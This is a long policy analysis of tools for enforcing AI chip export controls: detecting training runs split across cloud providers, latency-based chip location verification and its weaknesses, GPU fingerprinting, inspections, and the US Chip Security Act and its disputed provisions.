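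A limit of 1e26 operations in three years would flag many customers. Running about 1,070 H100s at full speed for that long exceeds it, whatever they are used for, and many ordinary businesses rent that much. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be large enough to matter. An accurate classifier would mainly help inspectors decide which flagged customers to visit first.

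Seferis and Fist also argue that the parts of a run must exchange data if they work at the same time. In ordinary training, each copy of the model shares an update about as large as the model itself after every step. They acknowledge that a run is harder to detect this way if it uses methods that let distant machines train together with little communication, but they think the remaining traffic would still be large and regular enough to notice unless the parts could train almost independently.

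### Ten customers at ten providers

If ten companies each rent 400 H100s for the same 90 days, each from a different provider, the rentals total 63 million TPP. Each provider sees only 6.3 million, about half the threshold of the November 2026 rule, which apparently doesn't add up rentals from unrelated operators.

At 40% efficiency, each company could perform about 1.2e24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If all ten trained one model together, and the distance between them didn't slow the training, they would pass that threshold on day 74 and need two years to reach 1e26 FLOP.

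Seferis and Fist's first stage would work well here. Each rental amounts to 3.1e24 operations at full speed, so every provider would label its customer as at least potentially training. But the second stage runs separately for each customer code. With ten codes, the regulator would see ten modest customers, none near the limit for an inspection, instead of one customer with 4,000 H100s, almost four times the limit on the rate.

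Detection therefore depends on someone linking the customers, and the relevant facts are scattered:

| Fact | Who has it now | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Common owner | Each provider, if its identity check reached the real owner | That one person or company controls the ten customers |
| Matching periods | Each provider, in its billing records | That the rentals could belong to one project |
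| Data moving between sites | Each provider, for its own customer's traffic | That the machines may be working together |

A common owner would be the simplest link between accounts, but shell companies are designed to hide it. Even if every provider had found the real owner, the regulator could miss the connection if it received customer codes instead of names. If each provider made up its own codes, the regulator couldn't recognise even the same company at two providers. The providers would need a shared method of creating codes, based on owners as well as account holders, or the regulator would need the names.

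Matching rental periods prove little on their own, because many unrelated companies rent similar numbers of chips at similar times. They are mainly useful for deciding which customers' traffic to compare.

The traffic is better evidence of a joint run. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. One transfer of that size could be a backup or a new dataset, but ten sites repeatedly sending similar amounts at the same moments would be much harder to explain. Providers already meter data entering and leaving their clusters, but a monthly total on a bill wouldn't show the timing. Providers would have to keep more detailed logs, and someone would have to compare the logs from all ten sites.

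The natural choice for this role is a public body that can demand ownership records, rental dates and traffic logs from every provider. No government appears to have such a body for computing power. It would also need reports from small providers, because 400 H100s fit in 50 servers and draw about half a megawatt. Many more than ten companies could host them, so the assumption of a handful of providers no longer holds.

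Keeping each part small limits the total compute of a split run. To match Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 400 rentals of this size, or 16 providers supplying 10,000 H100s each. Each of those 16 providers would know it had a very large customer. Splitting is therefore a bigger threat to low thresholds, such as the EU's 1e25 FLOP or 12 million TPP, than to a rule aimed only at the world's largest models.

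### The costs of pooling records

A central record of large rentals would show when each developer had started on its next model and roughly how big it would be. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want this information. Customer codes would give the largest developers little protection, because anyone who follows the industry could guess who had just rented 50,000 chips. Direct exchanges between providers also raise antitrust problems, which is one reason to prefer a public body.

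To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is sensible for a single large customer but doesn't work for a split run, because none of the ten providers in the example has reason to be suspicious. The connection between the rentals would be found only if providers reported ordinary rentals too.

Reporting ordinary rentals produces false matches. If ten providers each had 200 customers of roughly this size, there would be 1.8 million possible pairs of customers at different providers. If one pair in 10,000 matched by coincidence, inspectors would have 180 false leads. Ownership data can also mislead. Under the 25% test that Egan and Heim borrow from banking, an investor who held a quarter of the shares in each of five start-ups would count as a beneficial owner of all five, even if they were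 rivals. Many companies also rent from several clouds for ordinary reasons, such as price or protection against failures.

Foreign providers may not report at all. In the example, if three of the ten providers didn't report, the regulator could still see 2,800 H100s, enough to trigger an inspection if it knew that the customers at the other seven were connected. If eight didn't report, it would see only 800. Customers with something to hide would also have a reason to choose providers that don't report.

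Governments have reason to distrust a shared system. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to help the state, and American surveillance orders that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. They suggest that American providers could instead report to the allied government of the country where the customer is based, perhaps on condition that it shares some of the information. This would ease objections to sending every report to the US government. But if the ten customers were based in ten countries, each government would receive a report of one rental of 6.3 million TPP, and the governments would have to compare their records, as the providers would have had to.

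## How a chip's location can be verified

Pooling rental records helps only with chips whose operators submit reports. If a smuggler moves a server from Malaysia to an undeclared site in China, nobody at the new site submits any, and the export papers still list the Malaysian address. Location verification means confirming which country or region a chip is in after its sale. The most developed proposal is to time the chip's reply to a message.

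Brass and Aarne set out the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Congress is considering a bill that would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

### Timing a reply

The check needs a trusted server in a known place, usually called a landmark server, and a chip with a secret key stored inside it. It has four steps:

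1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which shows which chip sent it.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The signature is a form of attestation. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner can't reuse an old reply. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, since the server does all the timing.

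Light travels through a glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, which is roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel out and back, so half of the time counts towards the distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to calculate its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, so the calculation has to be quick.

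Suppose a company says that its chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore times the reply:

| Round trip | Maximum distance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore and can't be in mainland China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip could be as far away as Jakarta, but not in mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Johor or in Shenzhen |
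| No reply | None | The chip could be anywhere |

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 ms to reply to a message from Singapore. A reply that takes 30 ms could come from Shenzhen over a good connection or from Johor over a bad one, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a message from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart, travelled 11,050 km and passed through Stockholm twice.

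Delays can be even less informative than this. Brass and Aarne found that round trips averaged about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

### Why only a fast reply proves anything

A reply can't travel through fibre faster than light does, so a fast reply proves that the chip is close. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because anyone can hold a reply back or send it by a longer route.

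The server should therefore send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. If a chip replies in 30 ms 99 times and in 2 ms once, it was within 200 km of the server for that one reply. Congestion probably explains the slower replies, and averaging the times would hide how close the chip was.

If a regulator wants to find a chip whose location is unknown, the server network has to convert reply times into distances, and the chip's owner can distort those distances by adding delay. In a 2010 study that Brass and Aarne cite, Gill and colleagues used this method to shift a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

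Export enforcement can use an easier test, which is whether the chip has been shown to be outside a forbidden country. Brass and Aarne suggest a fixed time limit for the chip's reply. If the reply takes longer, the regulator treats the location as unproven and investigates, so the owner gains nothing by adding delay. The drawback is that honest owners with poor connections are investigated too.

Brass and Aarne illustrate the test with published delays from a server in Osaka, which they treat as one-way times. The delay for a chip in Tokyo was 4.665 ms, so the chip could be at most 933 km from the server, which rules out China. The delay for a chip in Shanghai was 24.24 ms, or at most 4,848 km, so the test couldn't rule out China. Published ping times are normally round trips. If these are, both distances should be halved, but the conclusions would be the same.

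Some location methods convert delay into distance using speeds typical of the internet rather than the maximum possible speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, describes one that compares a chip's reply times with past delays to each server and picks the location that fits best. This can give a more precise answer, but a company with a private fibre line could exceed the typical speeds and make its chip appear closer to a server than it is.

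A private line doesn't defeat the simple bound, because the formula already assumes a straight, uncongested cable. Radio and laser links through air or space could defeat it, since light travels about 50% faster there than in glass. A cautious regulator could allow for this by using 150 km per millisecond of round trip instead of 100. A 2 ms reply to Singapore would still rule out China, but the locations of other chips would be harder to prove. Based on some experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought this stricter test might fail more than half the time to clear chips that were close by.

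### How many servers it takes

The server has to be closer to the chip than to the nearest forbidden territory, with some room for ordinary delays. That is easy in Brazil but difficult near the border of a forbidden territory. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdańsk would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. A chip in the same city might miss that limit if its traffic went through Warsaw.

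Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen servers at most would give enough coverage worldwide, with more of them in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. They estimated that building the scheme and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 per year.

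That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same range, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' firmware (their built-in software). The estimates have grown considerably, but even the highest is small compared with the trade. At the Lui indictment's price of $282,000 per server, $12.5 million would buy 44 servers.

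Someone who took control of one of the network's servers could make it report a false time, so that a distant chip appeared to be nearby. Brass and Aarne cite work in which control of a third of the servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Servers inside China would give more precise readings there, but the Chinese state could take control of them. That risk is a good reason to keep the servers for the simpler test in friendly countries.

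### What trials have found

Researchers have built a basic version of the delay check for Nvidia's H100, showing that the method can run on existing chips. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so a government might be able to rent much of the network instead of building it. Avellar and Grunewald call the demonstration "rudimentary", and it doesn't show how well the method would work with thousands of chips and an owner who wanted to cheat.

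A more recent trial has better figures for precision. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented graphics processors (GPUs) from commercial providers and tested whether each was where the provider claimed. They then ran the same test on 11 false locations around the world.

The first attempt used 30 public servers, and its tightest limit was 3,168 km. It rejected nine of the false locations but accepted Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia. The test of a machine with an Nvidia B200 used 169 measuring devices from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network for testing internet connections. One device gave a physically impossible reading, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations.

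The distance to the nearest device made a large difference. The device closest to the B200 got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the chip could be at most 79 km away from it. For an older V100, measured with almost the same number of devices, the best limit from a single device was 298 km, and the combined estimate was accurate only to within 270 km.

The results are encouraging for telling countries apart, but the machines' operators weren't trying to hide anything. For the B200, the devices also timed a connection to the computer that held the chip, not a reply signed by the chip. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for the distance calculation than for the complete check.

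Better coverage may not improve precision much further. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*, a November 2026 article that draws on reporting by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that such a system could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 km, even in the best conditions. A signal's round trip over that distance takes only 0.2 ms, so small delays in a router or in the chip's own calculation would affect the estimate. Brass and Aarne cite experiments with a median error below 10 km, but most academic work in this area doesn't consider an owner who manipulates the result.

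A precision of 20 km is good enough to tell Malaysia from China. It can't reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city.

### Nvidia's software and commercial services

Reuters reported in December 2025, in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that checks a chip's location. Installing it would be optional for the chip's owner. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. It was to be available first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, and the company was looking at ways to support older chips.

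Nvidia presented the software as a tool for managing large numbers of chips. It would warn operators about faults, overheating and inconsistent settings, and it would send readings to Nvidia's cloud but could not change anything on the machines. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reported that Nvidia stressed the software contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

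The product, Nvidia Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It is free for owners of Nvidia's data-center chips, and Nvidia has published the code that runs on customers' machines, according to Converge Digest. At release, its attestation feature worked on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to daily.dev. It did not support the H100 and H200, which account for much of the known smuggling, even though researchers had already demonstrated a delay check on the H100.

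It is less clear whether the released product includes the delay check. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* described the location feature more loosely, as an estimate based on network readings and system settings. Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 paper still described Nvidia's delay-based check as in development.

The larger problem for enforcement is that installing the software is optional. An honest operator might use it to find a missing server or reassure a supplier. A smuggler wouldn't install it, and its absence isn't suspicious as long as many honest companies don't install it either.

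Other companies sell location checks directly to exporters. GeoComply offers "latency-based location verification" on its product page, *Location verification for export controls*. In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), it also urged Congress to make location verification part of export control, a change that could bring it customers. Lucid Computing is developing signed certificates that would identify a chip and record where it was at a particular time and who had access to it, according to El Español. An exporter could make such checks a condition of sale without waiting for a law, though the buyer would have to keep the chips connected.

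### The secret key, and fingerprints as a replacement

The method assumes that only the chip can sign the reply. As long as the key stays inside the chip, placing another computer near the landmark server to relay messages doesn't help, because the challenge still has to travel to the chip and back, and the measured response time includes that trip.

If someone extracts a chip's key, another device can sign for the chip. The server would then measure the distance to that device, while the real chip could be anywhere. Current chips protect their keys well against ordinary software attacks, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

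This weakness is less serious for large shipments than for single chips. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys and keep all the false replies consistent. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, accepts that software methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware but similarly expects them to deter projects that need thousands of chips.

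One way to protect the key is to enclose the chip and a small security processor in a sealed case that would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

Tee and Happel propose a method that doesn't need the key. No two chips are exactly alike when they leave the factory, and the tiny differences affect the timing of their internal operations. In their test, the processing units on a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. The fingerprint changes with a random number given as input, so an owner can't reuse an old fingerprint. The manufacturer would record many fingerprints from each chip before selling it.

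In a test of this method on 24 rented H200s, each chip ran two input numbers ten times each, for 480 runs in all. A single new run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs identified the right chip every time.

These are good results for chips of the same model, but 24 chips is a small sample. If the single-run error rate held for 100,000 chips, each round of checks would produce about 1,200 mistakes. Tee and Happel also say they still need to find out whether fingerprints remain stable as chips age, change temperature or are moved.

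Timing seems to me the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark server has to subtract from the total to find the travel time. If the run time varied by only 1%, or 29 ms, the distance estimate would be uncertain by 2,900 km. An owner who found a way to run the test slightly faster could use the time saved to hide a move from Malaysia to China. Fingerprints may therefore work better for confirming a chip's identity than for measuring its distance.

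Testing identity and distance separately would create a loophole, though. If the chip proved its identity with a fingerprint and its distance with a signed reply, an owner who had extracted the signing key could use the real chip for the first test and another device for the second.

### Satellites, internet addresses and inspections

Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres in the open, but the signals hardly reach the inside of a data center. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and can be faked. University of Texas researchers used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. A regulator would also have to rely on the chip to report its position, which would be based on whatever signals it had received.

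An internet address is easier to look up because every connected machine uses one. Databases match addresses to places, but the address may belong to an intermediary in another country, so the lookup is useful for little more than a first check on careless owners.

Mobile-phone masts and wifi networks could locate a chip to within 50 to 500 metres in a city. But an engineer at the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that the chip would need an antenna and somebody would have to map the transmitters around it (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*). Brass and Aarne write that owners can manipulate these methods too.

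In a physical inspection, which doesn't depend on signals, inspectors would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly for effectiveness but consider it too expensive for routine use. BIS knows how many chips exporters shipped to a customer, but its general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory of the chips now on site.

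Serial numbers can also be false. Prosecutors allege that the dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried copied labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger check, in which the inspector switches on a chip and requests a signed reply. The inspector would already know the chip's location, and the signature would identify the chip, so the check would not rely on stickers or connection speed.

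A video inspection is cheaper than a visit in person. An auditor can use fixed cameras or direct an employee with a camera through the building. The auditor can ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video, but Avellar and Grunewald still rate video below a visit.

Another proposal is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips, identified by serial number, to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 100 of a company's 1,000 chips were missing, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. If only 10 were missing, the chance would fall to about 18%, so the method detects large diversions better than small ones.

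The disruption should be modest, because data centers already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. Meeting the deadline may be weaker evidence of a chip's location than Avellar and Grunewald hope, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Still, each time a chip was requested, a smuggler would have to get it out of China and through customs in time.

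A tracker in the shipment can locate chips in transit, when the other methods are weakest. I-Connect007 reported that five people in the server trade knew of trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments, usually hidden in the packaging. In one 2024 case, the trackers were inside the servers. Trackers can help investigators follow a suspicious shipment, but they stop being useful once someone finds them or throws the packaging away.

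### Chips that don't reply

A chip can't respond to a challenge while it is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. It also can't respond from a data center that its owner keeps off the internet, as some do for security. The delay check therefore works only after a chip is installed, while much of the alleged smuggling took place in transit. The servers in the Lui case, for instance, allegedly went on to China from Malaysia and Singapore, and might never have sent a reply from either country.

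A chip's failure to respond does not prove that it was diverted. If 5% of 100,000 registered chips were offline in a given week for ordinary reasons, a diverted shipment of a few hundred would not stand out among those 5,000. Inspectors would learn more from changes, such as 800 chips at one site that responded every day for a year and then all stopped in the same week.

Brass and Aarne recommend combining the check with a central register of chips, their owners and their declared locations. The regulator could then see which chips had never replied and which sites had unusually many unresponsive chips. It could also set a deadline for each chip's first reply after delivery. A missed deadline would be a reason to ask questions or send an inspector, though not evidence of a crime.

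Data centers that stay offline would probably need site inspections. A landmark server inside the building could time the chips' responses without an internet connection, but someone would have to check that the owner hadn't moved the server along with the chips.

### Where a chip is, and who uses it

If the chips Megaspeed imported had replied to a location-verification server in Malaysia within a few milliseconds, investigators would have known fairly quickly that the chips hadn't gone to China. The replies wouldn't have shown whether Alibaba was using the chips over the internet, because a chip's location doesn't depend on who rents it.

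Verifying a chip's location doesn't show whether its owner is complying with BIS's November 2026 rule on rentals. A data center in Johor could prove the location of every chip it owned and still supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies without a licence. Detecting that requires customer records. A chip's signed reply also doesn't show whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather.

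Evidence that a developer used a particular kind of chip may not show where the chip was. In November 2026, the research group UnemploymentLabs examined the published weights of several Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1. When a developer starts training, software fills the model with random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processing units the chip has. The group found patterns that matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States generally does not allow exporters to sell to China.

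According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the researchers stressed that their findings didn't show where the chips were or how the developers got access to them. The finished model would look the same whether the developers trained it on smuggled chips in China or on rented ones abroad.

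## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over mandatory tracking

A location check does little against smuggling if the chip's owner can decline it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require some way of detecting diversion for every advanced AI chip that goes abroad. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

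Occasional visits by an auditor who counts the chips in a data center could satisfy the bill's text, although politicians often describe it as a tracking law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland.

### What the bill would require

The most detailed recent text of the Chip Security Act is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the Act, offered it in June 2026 as an addition to the House's defence bill. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little.

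The June text covers data-center chips in category 3A090, computers in category 4A090 that contain them, and similar products under related headings. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and anything that its maker did not design or market for data centers. It also exempts foundries and does not apply to chips in the United States. Commerce would decide who else has to comply.

Every covered chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, would need a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce names. The text lists four kinds:

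- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- periodic statements that no chips are missing, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks that time a chip's reply to a trusted server
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

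The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are made by people and don't involve a secret key in the chip. An American company that makes an attestation must keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. If Commerce agreed, Google could vouch for the chips in its Singapore data center without installing anything on them.

Commerce would have to report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it plans to use, propose regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the deadlines would be 18 July, 16 September and 20 December 2027. A proposal published on the last permitted day would leave 95 days for public comments and revisions.

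The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to check the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a register of where each one is and who uses it. Breaking the rules would carry the same penalties as other export violations. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

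The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more staff at BIS and cost the government $12 million through 2031. This excludes what companies would spend on the mechanisms, because the office treats those as conditions of an export licence and not as a mandate on business. Running a worldwide network of landmark servers for one year would cost more than $12 million at the top of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's range, and exporters or chip designers would presumably have to pay for it.

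### How the text changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Huizenga introduced that May, was shorter and stricter. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gave Commerce more time and more choice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. The June amendment loosened it again:

| | Introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
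|---|---|---|---|
| What each exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Duty to report problems | Required | Required | Commerce may choose to include it |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
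| Adding those that Commerce finds appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

Most of the loosening was already in a July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which had the one-year deadline and listed audits and company statements as acceptable mechanisms.

The changes to the reporting duty are harder to judge. The 2025 bill required a licence holder to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that the wrong user had it, or that someone had tampered with it. An exporter rarely receives such information after a sale. The committee's version required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for repairs. This is much better for finding smuggled chips, because the licence holder would eventually have to report a chip that stopped replying. However,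 it no longer covers a chip that reaches the wrong user in a permitted country.

Under the June text, Commerce's final rule "may include" this duty but doesn't have to. If Commerce left it out, a company could notice that 800 chips had stopped responding and have no obligation under the Act to report it.

The June text also requires a less ambitious study of further mechanisms. The 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study ways to verify what chips were computing and to change how illegally acquired chips work, which could include disabling them. The June text mentions neither, although Commerce could still study any method it considered appropriate. It would have to study protection against tampering and estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. The first study would be due after two years, with annual updates for three more. Commerce would have up to two years after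 the first study to require improvements, so stronger checks might not arrive until four years after the law took effect.

Rehman considers these periods far too long and attributes them to industry pressure. The Center for a New American Security's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. At that rate, smugglers could move about 71,000 in the 185 days between the old deadline and the new one. The delay would probably add fewer smuggled chips than that, since no check would stop every shipment and the five-country licences may already have slowed the trade.

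The full year is also defensible. Commerce needed three years to propose its identity checks for cloud customers and does not appear to have finished them. With only 180 days, it might have had to impose a method before anyone had tested it against owners trying to cheat. Commerce could also move faster than the deadlines require, as Rehman notes.

### The bill's progress

The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Huizenga's press release, *UNANIMOUS*, reported a vote of 42 to 0. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which may have taken place earlier in the same meeting.

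Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which went to the Banking Committee. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries. The other, the Match Act, would limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

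The Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures and needed only Scott's approval.

At that point the negotiators had not released the final text, and the defence bill still had to pass. Eastland's sources expected the text within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. But in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got another chip measure removed from that year's defence bill. That measure, the Gain AI Act, would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

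The administration's position was less clear this time. It had added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act and given technical advice on the Match Act, but The Korea Times reported in November that President Trump had not spoken in favour of the bills.

### What supporters expect from it

Supporters argue that export paperwork has failed. Huizenga says smuggling networks and front companies keep moving American chips despite the current controls. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States exports these chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military won't end up with them.

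The known cases support this argument fairly well, since prosecutors allege that false papers passed several sellers' checks, but they support some mechanisms more than others. In the Lui case, the servers allegedly went on from Malaysia and Singapore to China. An audit at the approved site would have helped only if it came soon after delivery and the auditor could recognise a dummy server.

Supporters also argue that tracking would allow more exports. In the 2025 bill's opening statement, the U.S. House of Representatives looked forward to "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. For example, BIS might approve a sale to an unfamiliar Malaysian company if the chips' location had to be verified every week, but without that evidence, its only safe choice might be to refuse.

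The Congressional Budget Office instead expects the bill to lead to more licence denials, at least at first. Both predictions could come true if BIS first refused exporters that failed the new conditions and later relaxed its rules for those that met them. The June text calls for any recommendations Commerce has on loosening the controls but doesn't oblige it to make or follow any, so exporters would take on the new duty with no guarantee of looser controls.

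### Whether companies can comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

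Foster's memory of a private conversation is weaker evidence than Nvidia's own conduct, because he wants the bill to pass. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had previously been optional. Eastland reported that the software can locate processors for US government audits.

Nvidia can hardly maintain that such products can't exist while requiring its customers to use one. But the announcement doesn't show that the software works against a dishonest owner, so the association's word "untested" is still fair on that point. The new requirement also covers only neoclouds abroad, and a smuggler who buys through a front company may never appear among Nvidia's customers.

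The association's infeasibility objection is weak against the Act's text. Commerce may require only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, and the Act does not direct it to order physical changes to the hardware for location checks. If timed signals prove unreliable, Commerce can use audits instead. The objection was stronger against the 2025 bill, which required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days.

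### Backdoors and kill switches

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors and argued publicly that they should not have backdoors or kill switches.

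A basic location check doesn't need a backdoor, because the server that times the chip's reply doesn't have to read the owner's data or turn the chip off. But any added software can contain bugs that an attacker could exploit, and the owner has to trust whoever writes its updates. Outsiders can at least inspect the published part of Fleet Intelligence.

China's suspicion had some basis in Huizenga's original bill, which would have required Commerce to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work. The July 2025 draft added a clause to address such fears. Under the June 2026 House version, nothing in the section may "be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a block on working outside a permitted area) or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity.

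This protection is weaker than it looks because the clause only means that the Act wouldn't order Commerce to require a kill switch. It doesn't forbid one, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America. Under that bill, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. A foreign buyer could reasonably see this as a kill switch in effect.

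The dispute also affects legal sales. The June text covers chips sent to any foreign country and does not exempt licensed exports to China, though Commerce could vary the mechanism by region. A Chinese company that bought H200s lawfully might therefore have to accept American auditors or location software. The Korea Times reports that Beijing has repeatedly denounced all three bills as attempts to weaponize trade and technology. For now there is little such trade to disrupt. According to Eastland, Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

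### Whether the weakest mechanism would be enough

Commerce could meet the Act's requirement with any of the four kinds of mechanism, but some are much weaker than others. A company statement is probably the cheapest and depends most on trust. In the Super Micro case, the people accused of smuggling worked for the seller, and a dishonest manager could just as easily sign a false statement about chips in a data center. The wording also has a gap, because Commerce may accept a statement from any organisation it considers reliable, but the condition about continuous control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries.

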